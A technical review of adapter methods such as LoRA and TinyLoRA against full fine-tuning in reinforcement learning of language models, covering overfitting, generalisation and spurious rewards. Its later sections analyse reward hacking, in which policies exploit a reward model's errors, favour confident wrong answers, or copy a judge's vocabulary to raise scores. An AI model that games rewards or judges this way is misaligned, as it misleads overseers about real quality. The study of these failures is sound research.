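The reported accuracies also can't show a generalisation gap. At 256 answers per step, they are identical to the training accuracies at the end of the run. At 64 answers per step, 674 steps of eight questions cover 5,392 of the 5,399 problems, leaving only seven for a held-out test. During a single pass, though, the model answers each problem before training on it, so its training accuracy is close to its accuracy on new problems.

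Full fine-tuning is the best check on whether too many degrees of freedom caused the failure. It has about 23 times as many trainable parameters as rank-128 LoRA and can make any change to a weight matrix that LoRA can make. If that freedom were the cause, full fine-tuning should have failed at least as badly, yet it scored between 64% and 78% with all three seeds. The cause must involve how LoRA trains at high rank. Kazakov and Javat tested whether the effective rank of the updates explained the failure but found no threshold, because the failed rank-256 adapter had a higher effective rank than the working rank-64 one.

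Kazakov and Javat attribute their disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab to the combined effects of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training choices, rather than to a universal limit on rank. They acknowledge that tuning for each rank could change where the failure begins. The lab did tune for each rank, which might explain its better results. But both studies scaled the adapter by α/r, which makes the expected first update equal at every rank, and a learning rate of 0.00001 is not high for LoRA. So it is unclear why a rate that worked at rank 1 failed at rank 128. The most useful next experiment would be a learning-rate search at rank 128 under Kazakov and Javat's other settings.

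A structured adapter that is stable on one model can also collapse on another of the same size. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller version of QuanTA scored 26.6%, 0.8% and 21.9% with three seeds, while rank-16 LoRA scored between 27% and 34%.

### Performance on other problems

This study's best evidence for the adapter argument comes from AIME 2025 and 2026. Kazakov and Javat took models trained on DeepMath-Hard and tested them on these 60 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. The three adapters scored between 9.95% and 11.04%, while full fine-tuning scored 1.35%, even though it had done about as well as LoRA on DeepMath-Hard.

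Kazakov and Javat doubt that simple memorisation explains this result, because full fine-tuning had no clear advantage over LoRA on the training problems. They suggest that the full fine-tuning update may have been more closely tied to the topics, phrasing or solution style of DeepMath-Hard, which would be a form of overfitting that testing on more DeepMath-Hard problems could miss.

The learning rate may also explain full fine-tuning's weak AIME score. Full fine-tuning usually needs a rate about ten times lower than LoRA's. In Chen, Villar and Hayou's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, it worked best at about 0.000004 and collapsed at about 0.000015. The experiment's rate of 0.00001 lies between the two and may have changed the model more than necessary. Thinking Machines Lab found no such difference between the methods on AIME 2024 and 2025 when it trained the same base model with a rate chosen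 separately for each. The weak score is therefore a reason to repeat the experiment at lower rates, but doesn't establish that full fine-tuning generalises poorly.

A separate experiment on logic puzzles, from a collection called Enigmata, includes both training and held-out results.

| Trainable part | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 3.3% | 11.8% |
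| DoRA, rank 16 | 7.7% | 16.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 9.8% | 19.1% |
| QuanTA | 12.7% | 20.6% |

The evaluation set has a different mix of puzzles, so the difference between training and evaluation scores isn't a generalisation gap. Still, full fine-tuning scored 6.5 points higher than LoRA in training and 7.3 points higher on the evaluation set. What it learned beyond LoRA also helped on new puzzles, although this experiment used only one seed.

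### Low and high ranks on a small budget

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 reasoning problems, limiting each run to one graphics card and 24 hours. Full fine-tuning didn't fit in the card's memory, so they compared only LoRA ranks 8, 64 and 256.

At rank 256, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview improved steadily in training reward and on MATH-500, a separate test of 500 problems. They learned less at lower ranks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B had already been trained extensively in mathematics or reasoning. At rank 256, their training became unstable and their MATH-500 scores fell sharply, while at lower ranks their scores mostly stayed the same.

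In the cases Khan and colleagues describe, training reward and test accuracy generally rose or fell together, so the failures don't look like overfitting. They also found that the entropy of the model's next-token predictions changed up to three times as much at rank 256 as at rank 8. This supports part of premise 4, since the lower rank kept models closer to their starting behaviour. But it limited improvement in some models and damage in others.

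The final tests on competition problems are hard to interpret. DeepScaleR's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and from 58.8% to 79.2% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, however, all 18 scores changed by at most 0.1 points after training. Scores based on sampled answers usually vary by more than that even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers may have reused the original answers by mistake. The 18 scores are therefore weak evidence that improvements on easier problems fail to carry over to harder ones.

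### Different adapters at the same rank

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning with more than a dozen kinds of adapter in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. In the table, the reported average is the paper's own figure, and the plain mean is the unweighted mean of its six benchmark scores.

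| Trainable part | Reported average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% | 40.6% |
| MiLoRA, rank 32 | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The two averages differ by several points. By the plain mean, rank-32 LoRA did not improve on the untrained model. DoRA scored highest on both averages, and full fine-tuning scored higher than plain LoRA. On a seven-billion-parameter model, however, DoRA's reported lead over LoRA was 0.2 points instead of 4.1.

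Yin and colleagues conclude that plain LoRA is a poor choice for correctness rewards and that rank 1 is too small to learn complex reasoning. However, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method and tried only lower rates in their additional LoRA runs. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for developers, warns that people often mistakenly keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA. A higher rate might have improved LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show that rank 1 lacks capacity. Training has also succeeded with as few as thirteen parameters, which makes a lack of capacity an unlikely explanation.

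The worst results came from PiSSA and MiLoRA, which have the same rank as the LoRA adapter but different starting values. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix and MiLoRA from the weakest. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that both can improve on plain LoRA in supervised training. Under correctness rewards, MiLoRA's training reward rose and then fell, while PiSSA ended with almost no correct answers.

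Yin and colleagues attribute both failures to updates concentrated in the strongest pretrained directions, which reinforcement learning normally leaves unchanged. The shared learning rate may also have contributed, because PiSSA starts with large values in both A and B, so a given change to either has a greater effect on their product. Under either explanation, adapters of the same rank can perform very differently, so rank alone does not reliably predict whether training will succeed.

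Results also conflict on whether to give some layers a higher rank than others. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, AdaLoRA, which allocates rank across layers automatically, scored 44.2%, slightly better than plain LoRA. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that adaptive rank allocation fails under GRPO, based on single-seed runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 200 test problems.

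### The missing measurement

None of these comparisons measured the generalisation gap for both full fine-tuning and an adapter. Several also used at most one pass over the data, which gives a gap little chance to form. In the twenty-pass run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues described in the opening section, the gap opened only after the fifth pass.

A direct test would train models with both methods for many passes on a few hundred problems, tune the learning rate for each method, and score every saved model on both the training and test problems. Chen, Villar and Hayou's experiment with 500 problems comes closest, but they used the test rewards to study learning rates rather than overfitting.

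| Study | Model | Training problems | LoRA ranks | Learning rate | Training and held-out results | Generalisation gap measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 (MATH), plus GSM8K | 1 and higher | Searched for each method | Equal peak accuracy | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepMath (about 103,000) | Several | Searched for each method | Nearly identical learning curves; similar AIME scores | No |
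| Chen, Villar and Hayou | Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 1 to 256 | Searched for each method | Similar peaks across ranks in training and on 50 held-out problems | No, but they report both rewards |
| mlsquare | Qwen3-1.7B | 7,500 | 1, 16, 256 | Searched for each method | LoRA matches full fine-tuning | No |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | Not stated (part of the OpenR1-Math-220k collection) | 1 | Fixed, ten times higher for LoRA | Equal training reward; no held-out score | No |
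| kalomaze | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (name sorting) | Not stated | 1 to 64 | Fixed, ten times higher for LoRA | Full fine-tuning slightly ahead in training; no held-out score | No |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B-Base | 5,399 | 1 to 256 | Same for every rank | 73% to 79% up to rank 64, under 5% above it; full fine-tuning 77%, but only 1.35% on AIME | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Five models up to 1.5B | 7,000 | 8, 64, 256 | No full fine-tuning for comparison | At rank 256, training and test scores rise in some models and fall in others | No |
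| Yin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 17,400 | 1 to 32 | Same for every method | Reported held-out average: full fine-tuning 44.9%, LoRA 42.5%, DoRA 46.6% | No |

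## Training on one example, and training thirteen parameters

If the argument for adapters is right, full fine-tuning on a single problem should overfit badly, and an adapter with a few parameters should hardly overfit at all. Researchers have tried both extremes with correctness rewards.

### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train several models on one mathematics problem. They almost certainly used full fine-tuning, since they describe no adapter and saved complete copies of each model, though they don't say that every weight could change.

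Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 in all. One of the problems asks for a wind speed, and its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key gives 12.8. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Given those odds, the model, which has about 1.5 billion weights, needs about 4 bits of information (−log₂ 0.063) to learn that 12.8 earns the reward, however many answers it writes.

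The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the wind problem alone or on a set of 1,209 problems that includes it.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
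| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on the wind problem alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a single geometry problem raised it to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209 problems. Most of the other single problems tested also raised the score by at least 28 points. These figures are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported the one that did best on the benchmarks.

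### Learning after the problem is solved

Accuracy on the wind problem approached 100% before step 100, but the benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, the benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Once all eight answers in a group are right, the reward no longer changes the weights. Training continued because the loss also included an entropy bonus, a term that favours spreading probability over more tokens. The bonus changes the weights directly and also makes the model vary its answers, some of which are wrong. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 128 groups would contain a wrong answer. A single wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65, so a rare mistake leads to a strong correction.

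Wang and colleagues suggest that these corrections restrain the model. The entropy bonus encourages new ways of answering, and the reward penalises those that no longer solve the training problem. Without the bonus, scores improved little after step 150. But training with the policy-gradient term alone still reached 71.8% on MATH-500, so most of the total gain did not depend on the bonus. Adding weight decay and a penalty for moving away from the original model made no significant difference, so full fine-tuning did not need either to generalise from one problem.

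The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million sampled answers, its answers to the wind problem began to mix the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. These answers still earned the full reward, which depended only on the final result. On test problems, the model continued to write readable solutions, and its MATH-500 score at step 1,860 was 74.0%, the best of the run.

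This result supports only part of premise 3. The reward did not determine how the model should write its working, and with training the model came to write nonsense in its working on the training example. But it did not do so on the test problems, so leaving the working unconstrained did little harm. The entropy bonus probably contributed to the nonsense as well, since training on that bonus alone soon reduced test accuracy to zero.

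Wrong feedback did more damage. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer key to 4, which the model could learn to give, the best MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 57.0%. When they changed it to an implausibly large number, the model never produced that answer and so earned no reward, and the best score was 64.4%. Learning a false answer to one problem therefore hurt the model's performance on other problems more than receiving no reward did.

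Some models also did less well with the single problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's benchmark scores began to decline after about 100 steps, but kept improving for longer with four or 16 problems. Those scores aren't enough to determine whether the decline was overfitting or a training collapse. The study also didn't test whether training an adapter on the same problem would have delayed the decline or the nonsense output.

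### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to reduce the number of trainable parameters to as few as one. Even a rank-1 LoRA has millions of parameters on a model with several billion weights. TinyLoRA gets below that in three steps.

1. LoRA-XS, an earlier method, splits a pretrained matrix W into independent directions and keeps the r strongest. It stores their output directions in U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V, and freezes all three. Training changes only a small r × r matrix R:

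   W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

   At rank 2, R has four entries, however large W is.

2. TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains only the amount of each:

   R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

   With u = 1, the change to each matrix has a fixed pattern, and training sets only its size and sign.

3. Several matrices share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, so 13 parameters mean that each number controls about 15 matrices.

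This resembles the random subspaces used to measure intrinsic dimension, except that the subspace lies within the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues kept two frozen directions (r = 2) in their main experiments. Keeping more made results worse, possibly because the few trained parameters became harder to optimise.

### Accuracy with thirteen parameters

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes in total) with GRPO on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%, and training a single parameter added about four points.

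Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Adapters this small barely improved on the untrained model even on the training problems, so they were learning too little rather than overfitting. Morris and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that rewards separate useful information from irrelevant detail. But the model did not write these solutions, so supervised training may also have had to teach it an unfamiliar style. The researchers acknowledge that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

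An update this small can store very little about its training set. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers each, supply at most 90,000 bits of reward, but thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208. Xu and Raginsky's bound therefore limits the average generalisation gap to about 10 points. Zhu, Alur and Kang relied on the same compactness for their guarantees. The bound doesn't show that full fine-tuning has a larger gap, and Morris and colleagues did not measure the gap for either method.

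They also trained on a harder set of 8,523 problems. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the average includes a sixth benchmark, Minerva Math.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.1% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 36.3% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
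| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 38.8% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 392 | 92.2% | 77.0% | 40.1% | 16.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 40.4% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters recovered about two-thirds of full fine-tuning's average gain, and training 196 recovered 87%. The smallest updates therefore generalised nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but not better. Some adapters scored higher than full fine-tuning on individual benchmarks, but the 2.5-point lead on AMC 2023 amounts to one problem out of 40. Full fine-tuning also had the highest average on the two other Qwen models, by 1.1 and 4.5 points. Larger adapters tended to earn higher training rewards and test scores, which would be unexpected if extra parameters mainly caused overfitting.

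The comparison may favour the adapters. Morris and colleagues searched seven learning rates for each adapter size, but took the scores for full fine-tuning and the untrained model from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo. That study's GSM8K score for the untrained model was 88.2%, not 76%. The newsletter post *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* therefore describes the gain from 13 parameters as a much less striking rise, from around 88% to about 91%.

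### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The main objection to both experiments is that the models may already have had the skill. If so, training only had to bring it out, which could take very little data and very few parameters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known evidence for this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with rewards of decreasing quality.

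| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

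Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which takes effect once a token's probability has moved a set proportion, often 20%, from its old value. For a token with an old probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. No probability can reach 1.08, so clipping can limit how far this token's probability falls but not how far it rises. Upward and downward updates from random rewards would otherwise balance, so clipping tends to make already likely tokens more likely.

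In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this strengthened a useful habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. With clipping turned off, training no longer improved accuracy reliably. Making the model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

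*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse.

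That experiment is good evidence that a model can learn something from correct rewards that it can't learn from random ones. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the earlier gains, because long arithmetic expressions also require a different kind of reasoning from MATH-500 problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

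### Low starting scores

Some of the reported gains may come from poor measurement of the untrained models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement-learning papers, including those on training with one problem and on spurious rewards. In most of them, the scores reported before training were well below official or standardised results for the same models, and some trained models scored lower than a properly tested untrained model.

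TinyLoRA's baseline raises the same concern. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a score of 75.5% on MATH without further training, whereas TinyLoRA's baseline for the same model is 64.6% on MATH-500. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the official score is slightly higher than the 74.6% TinyLoRA reached by training 13 parameters, so part of the improvement over its baseline may only have compensated for an unsuitable prompt.

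As a control, Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without updating its weights. Its average on the six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, a gain 84% as large as the one from training on that problem. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than half as much from the prompt as from training.

They also trained the smaller model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. Training on only the wind problem with this reward raised MATH-500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to match the key. Learning to present a finished answer therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gain. They then used a second language model to search the untrained model's responses for a correct answer anywhere in the text. It found one in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the official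 score of 36.0%, so the untrained model was not simply putting correct answers in the wrong place. About 40% of the responses contained repetition, which may have kept the model from finishing.

Answer format is a bigger concern outside mathematics. Training on the geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. But Lyu (2026) found in *Same Answer, New Box* that 82% of such gains in four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models came from where the trained model wrote its answer. Lyu found almost no such effect on free-form mathematics when scoring used only the answer box. Wang and colleagues' result on science questions is therefore weak evidence that training on one problem improves reasoning in other subjects.

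### Results on Llama models

If these results depend on skills that Qwen acquired in pretraining, other models should benefit less. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Training on one problem rarely helped them either. Wang and colleagues did find that it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the 43.2% the model reached with 1,209 problems. But the model's performance began to decline within 200 steps in almost every run, including those with the larger set.

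Random rewards may also be useful for models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt also included general instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the prompts contained no problem to solve, training could not have taught the models any solutions. The instructions may have brought out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforced.

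Very small adapters also work less well on Llama. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, and it needed about 500 to reach 85%. When three-billion-parameter models were compared with 100 trained parameters each, Llama scored 60% and Qwen 74%. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama generally needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to perform equally well. They suggest that the pretrained model already has the knowledge needed for these problems, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. If so, thirteen parameters can be enough to draw out an existing skill, but the experiments don't show that such a small update could teach a new one.

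## Overfitting an imperfect reward

Correctness rewards need an automatic check that is nearly always right, and no such check exists for whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful. Developers instead train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model (the policy) to earn high scores from it. The reward model makes mistakes, and the policy can exploit them on new questions as well as training questions. To prevent this over-optimisation, an adapter would have to make the policy less able to exploit the reward model's errors, because stopping it from memorising its training set would not be enough.

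### A rising score and falling quality

Given a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, reward-model training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score difference of 1 therefore predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a factual question, and people are too easily impressed by confidence.

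| Kind of answer | Share before training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 0 |
| Correct | 39% | 1 |
| Wrong, but long and confident | 1% | 2 |

With a divergence penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). Weakening the penalty therefore shifts probability toward the highest-scoring answers.

| 1/β | Average score | Correct answers | KL divergence |
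|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.41 | 39% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 72% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 63% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 41% | 2.31 |
| 6 | 1.91 | 9% | 3.98 |

The score rises throughout training. The policy improves at first because correct answers replace plainly wrong ones, but confident wrong answers, which start out rare, gain probability fastest and eventually displace the correct ones.

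A rank limit would not prevent this, because it doesn't restrict the size of an update. The log-probabilities of the three answers change in proportion to (0, 1, 2), apart from a shared constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If each answer were a single token, a rank-1 update to the output layer could produce the whole change.

Over-optimisation doesn't require training. If a developer samples several answers from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chosen answer is correct 91% of the time with eight samples, 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case in which only the prompt changed. The new prompt copied a judge model's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, without improving how precisely the system identified defects. Wahi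 argues that a more flexible method is not always more exposed to such errors, because a small change is enough to exploit an error close to the model's original behaviour.

### More comparisons of the same kind

In the example, people prefer the confident wrong answer to the correct one 73% of the time. A hundred comparisons between the two would be enough to estimate that figure to within about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 0.4. The extra comparisons would give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong ranking.

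More data can correct errors that come from having too few comparisons, but ordinary sampling supplies few of the comparisons needed between correct answers and confident wrong ones. If a developer draws 10,000 random pairs of answers from the untrained model, about 4,680 contain a correct answer and a plainly wrong one, and only 78 contain a correct answer and a confident wrong one. Yet when 1/β reaches 3, confident wrong answers make up 32% of the policy's output. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied this problem by reversing a reward model's ranking of either the best or the worst answers. Errors in ranking the best answers did little harm while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but caused its win rate to collapse as it moved further away.

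### Measurements with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to measure over-optimisation. A "gold" reward model labels pairs of answers in place of people. A proxy reward model, usually much smaller, learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. The gold model then grades the policy's answers.

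Gao and colleagues tested both reinforcement learning and choosing the best of several samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. If having more trainable weights by itself made over-optimisation worse, the gold score should have declined sooner or more steeply for larger policies.

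*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with newer models. On general instructions, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO lowered its win rate against reference answers from 37.8% to 26.9%. When a smaller model was trained to write summaries, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score collapsed, and the proxy's accuracy at judging the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, which is chance level. However, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on summaries rose from 35.6% to 89.9%, so an imperfect reward doesn't always have this effect.

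Ono and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from 116,000 (one for each prompt) to 2.3 million. With more than about one million, the proxy itself overfitted and the policies got worse.

Their remedy estimates, for each answer, how small a change in the reward model would flip the sign of the answer's advantage, and gives less weight to answers whose sign flips easily. It does not change the number of trainable weights. The remedy raised the win rate on general instructions from 26.9% to 48.6%, but the gold score still collapsed when the divergence penalty was very weak.

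### LoRA and a published checkpoint

Developers often assume that LoRA itself provides some protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls it "inherently more stable" because the low-rank constraint limits how far the policy can drift.

Early evidence for this view comes from *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023). The researchers trained Meta's language model LLaMA-7B against a reward model built from human preferences. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO, with a rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers. Language models judged the trained models' answers to 805 instructions against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The researchers also had each model write 183 short biographies and measured the share of factual claims that were true.

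| Model | Win rate | True claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, with penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| LoRA, with penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| LoRA, without penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

Sun and colleagues used a published fully fine-tuned model from AlpacaFarm, a project that released models and software for this kind of training, rather than training their own. Their LoRA runs matched its starting model, reward model, divergence penalty and batch size, but lasted 100 steps, while the published model had the equivalent of 40. LoRA's win rate was still rising until about step 100, so longer training could explain its lead of 0.8 points. That lead is also only about six of the 805 instructions, and it comes from comparing an average of three LoRA runs with a single fully fine-tuned model.

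Sun and colleagues also tuned LoRA's scale, α, and report that the default of 1 gave a win rate about six points lower than their choice of 64. AlpacaFarm had likewise selected its checkpoint using simulated win rates. The comparison is good evidence that LoRA can perform about as well as full fine-tuning, but it cannot establish that LoRA is better.

The factuality results are more suggestive of over-optimisation. Full fine-tuning had a higher win rate than the starting model but made a larger share of false claims. Answer length probably doesn't fully explain this. Longer answers may contain more obscure claims, but LoRA without the penalty made nearly as many claims per biography as full fine-tuning, and a larger share of them were true. This difference still depends on one published checkpoint.

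LoRA's good win rate without a penalty is weaker evidence of protection against overfitting than it seems, because Sun and colleagues never tested whether full fine-tuning also does well without one. They lacked the hardware to run it, and they acknowledge that this experiment is needed to verify their hypothesis that LoRA acts as a regulariser.

Their other measurements suggest that any protection is limited. By step 180, removing the penalty had made the divergence about six times as large. Win rates were highest at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and fell above that range, while the reward kept rising until about 0.16. A rank-8 adapter therefore seems to have over-optimised its reward at divergences between 0.12 and 0.16.

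### Google's comparison across ranks

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Google's PaLM 2 models. They first compared reward models on four datasets, where LoRA at ranks 1 to 16 gave accuracies within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

They then trained policies, using the same reward model for every method on a given task. A larger PaLM 2 model not used in training judged the results. The scores below are for the largest policy. The first and last rows give the share of acceptable outputs, and the others give win rates against a baseline.

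| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Helpful replies | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 87.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Summaries of messages | 73.2% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Operating a phone | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

Full fine-tuning and rank 16 both averaged 79.9% on the first four tasks. Rank 16 also beat rank 1 on four of the five tasks. If extra freedom had led the policies to exploit the reward model, the separate judge should have given the lower rank higher scores and full fine-tuning lower ones.

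All the policies were trained with a divergence penalty, and the comparison covers only final scores, so the runs may have ended before over-optimisation began under either method. Sidahmed and colleagues write that adapter methods "can be prone to over-fitting" and to reward hacking, and leave both problems to future work.

### Training without a divergence penalty

In the workshop paper *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Sun and colleagues could not, though with a different kind of reward. They trained models with one to three billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting.

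Divergence rose with rank in all three model families. It was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks up to 16. The extra divergence did no visible harm. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K at every rank from 4 to 128.

The researchers also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, running each with and without the penalty. In both cases, LoRA's divergence was about a tenth of full fine-tuning's. The penalty affected divergence much less than the choice of method did. The final reward for full fine-tuning was 3.0 with the penalty and zero without it. For LoRA, it was just under 4.0 in both cases.

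This is direct evidence that LoRA can be more stable than full fine-tuning without a penalty, but the failure was a training collapse rather than over-optimisation. The researchers used one random seed and report a single learning rate, 0.000005, which is typical for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA. LoRA may therefore have stayed close to the original model partly because its update steps were small.

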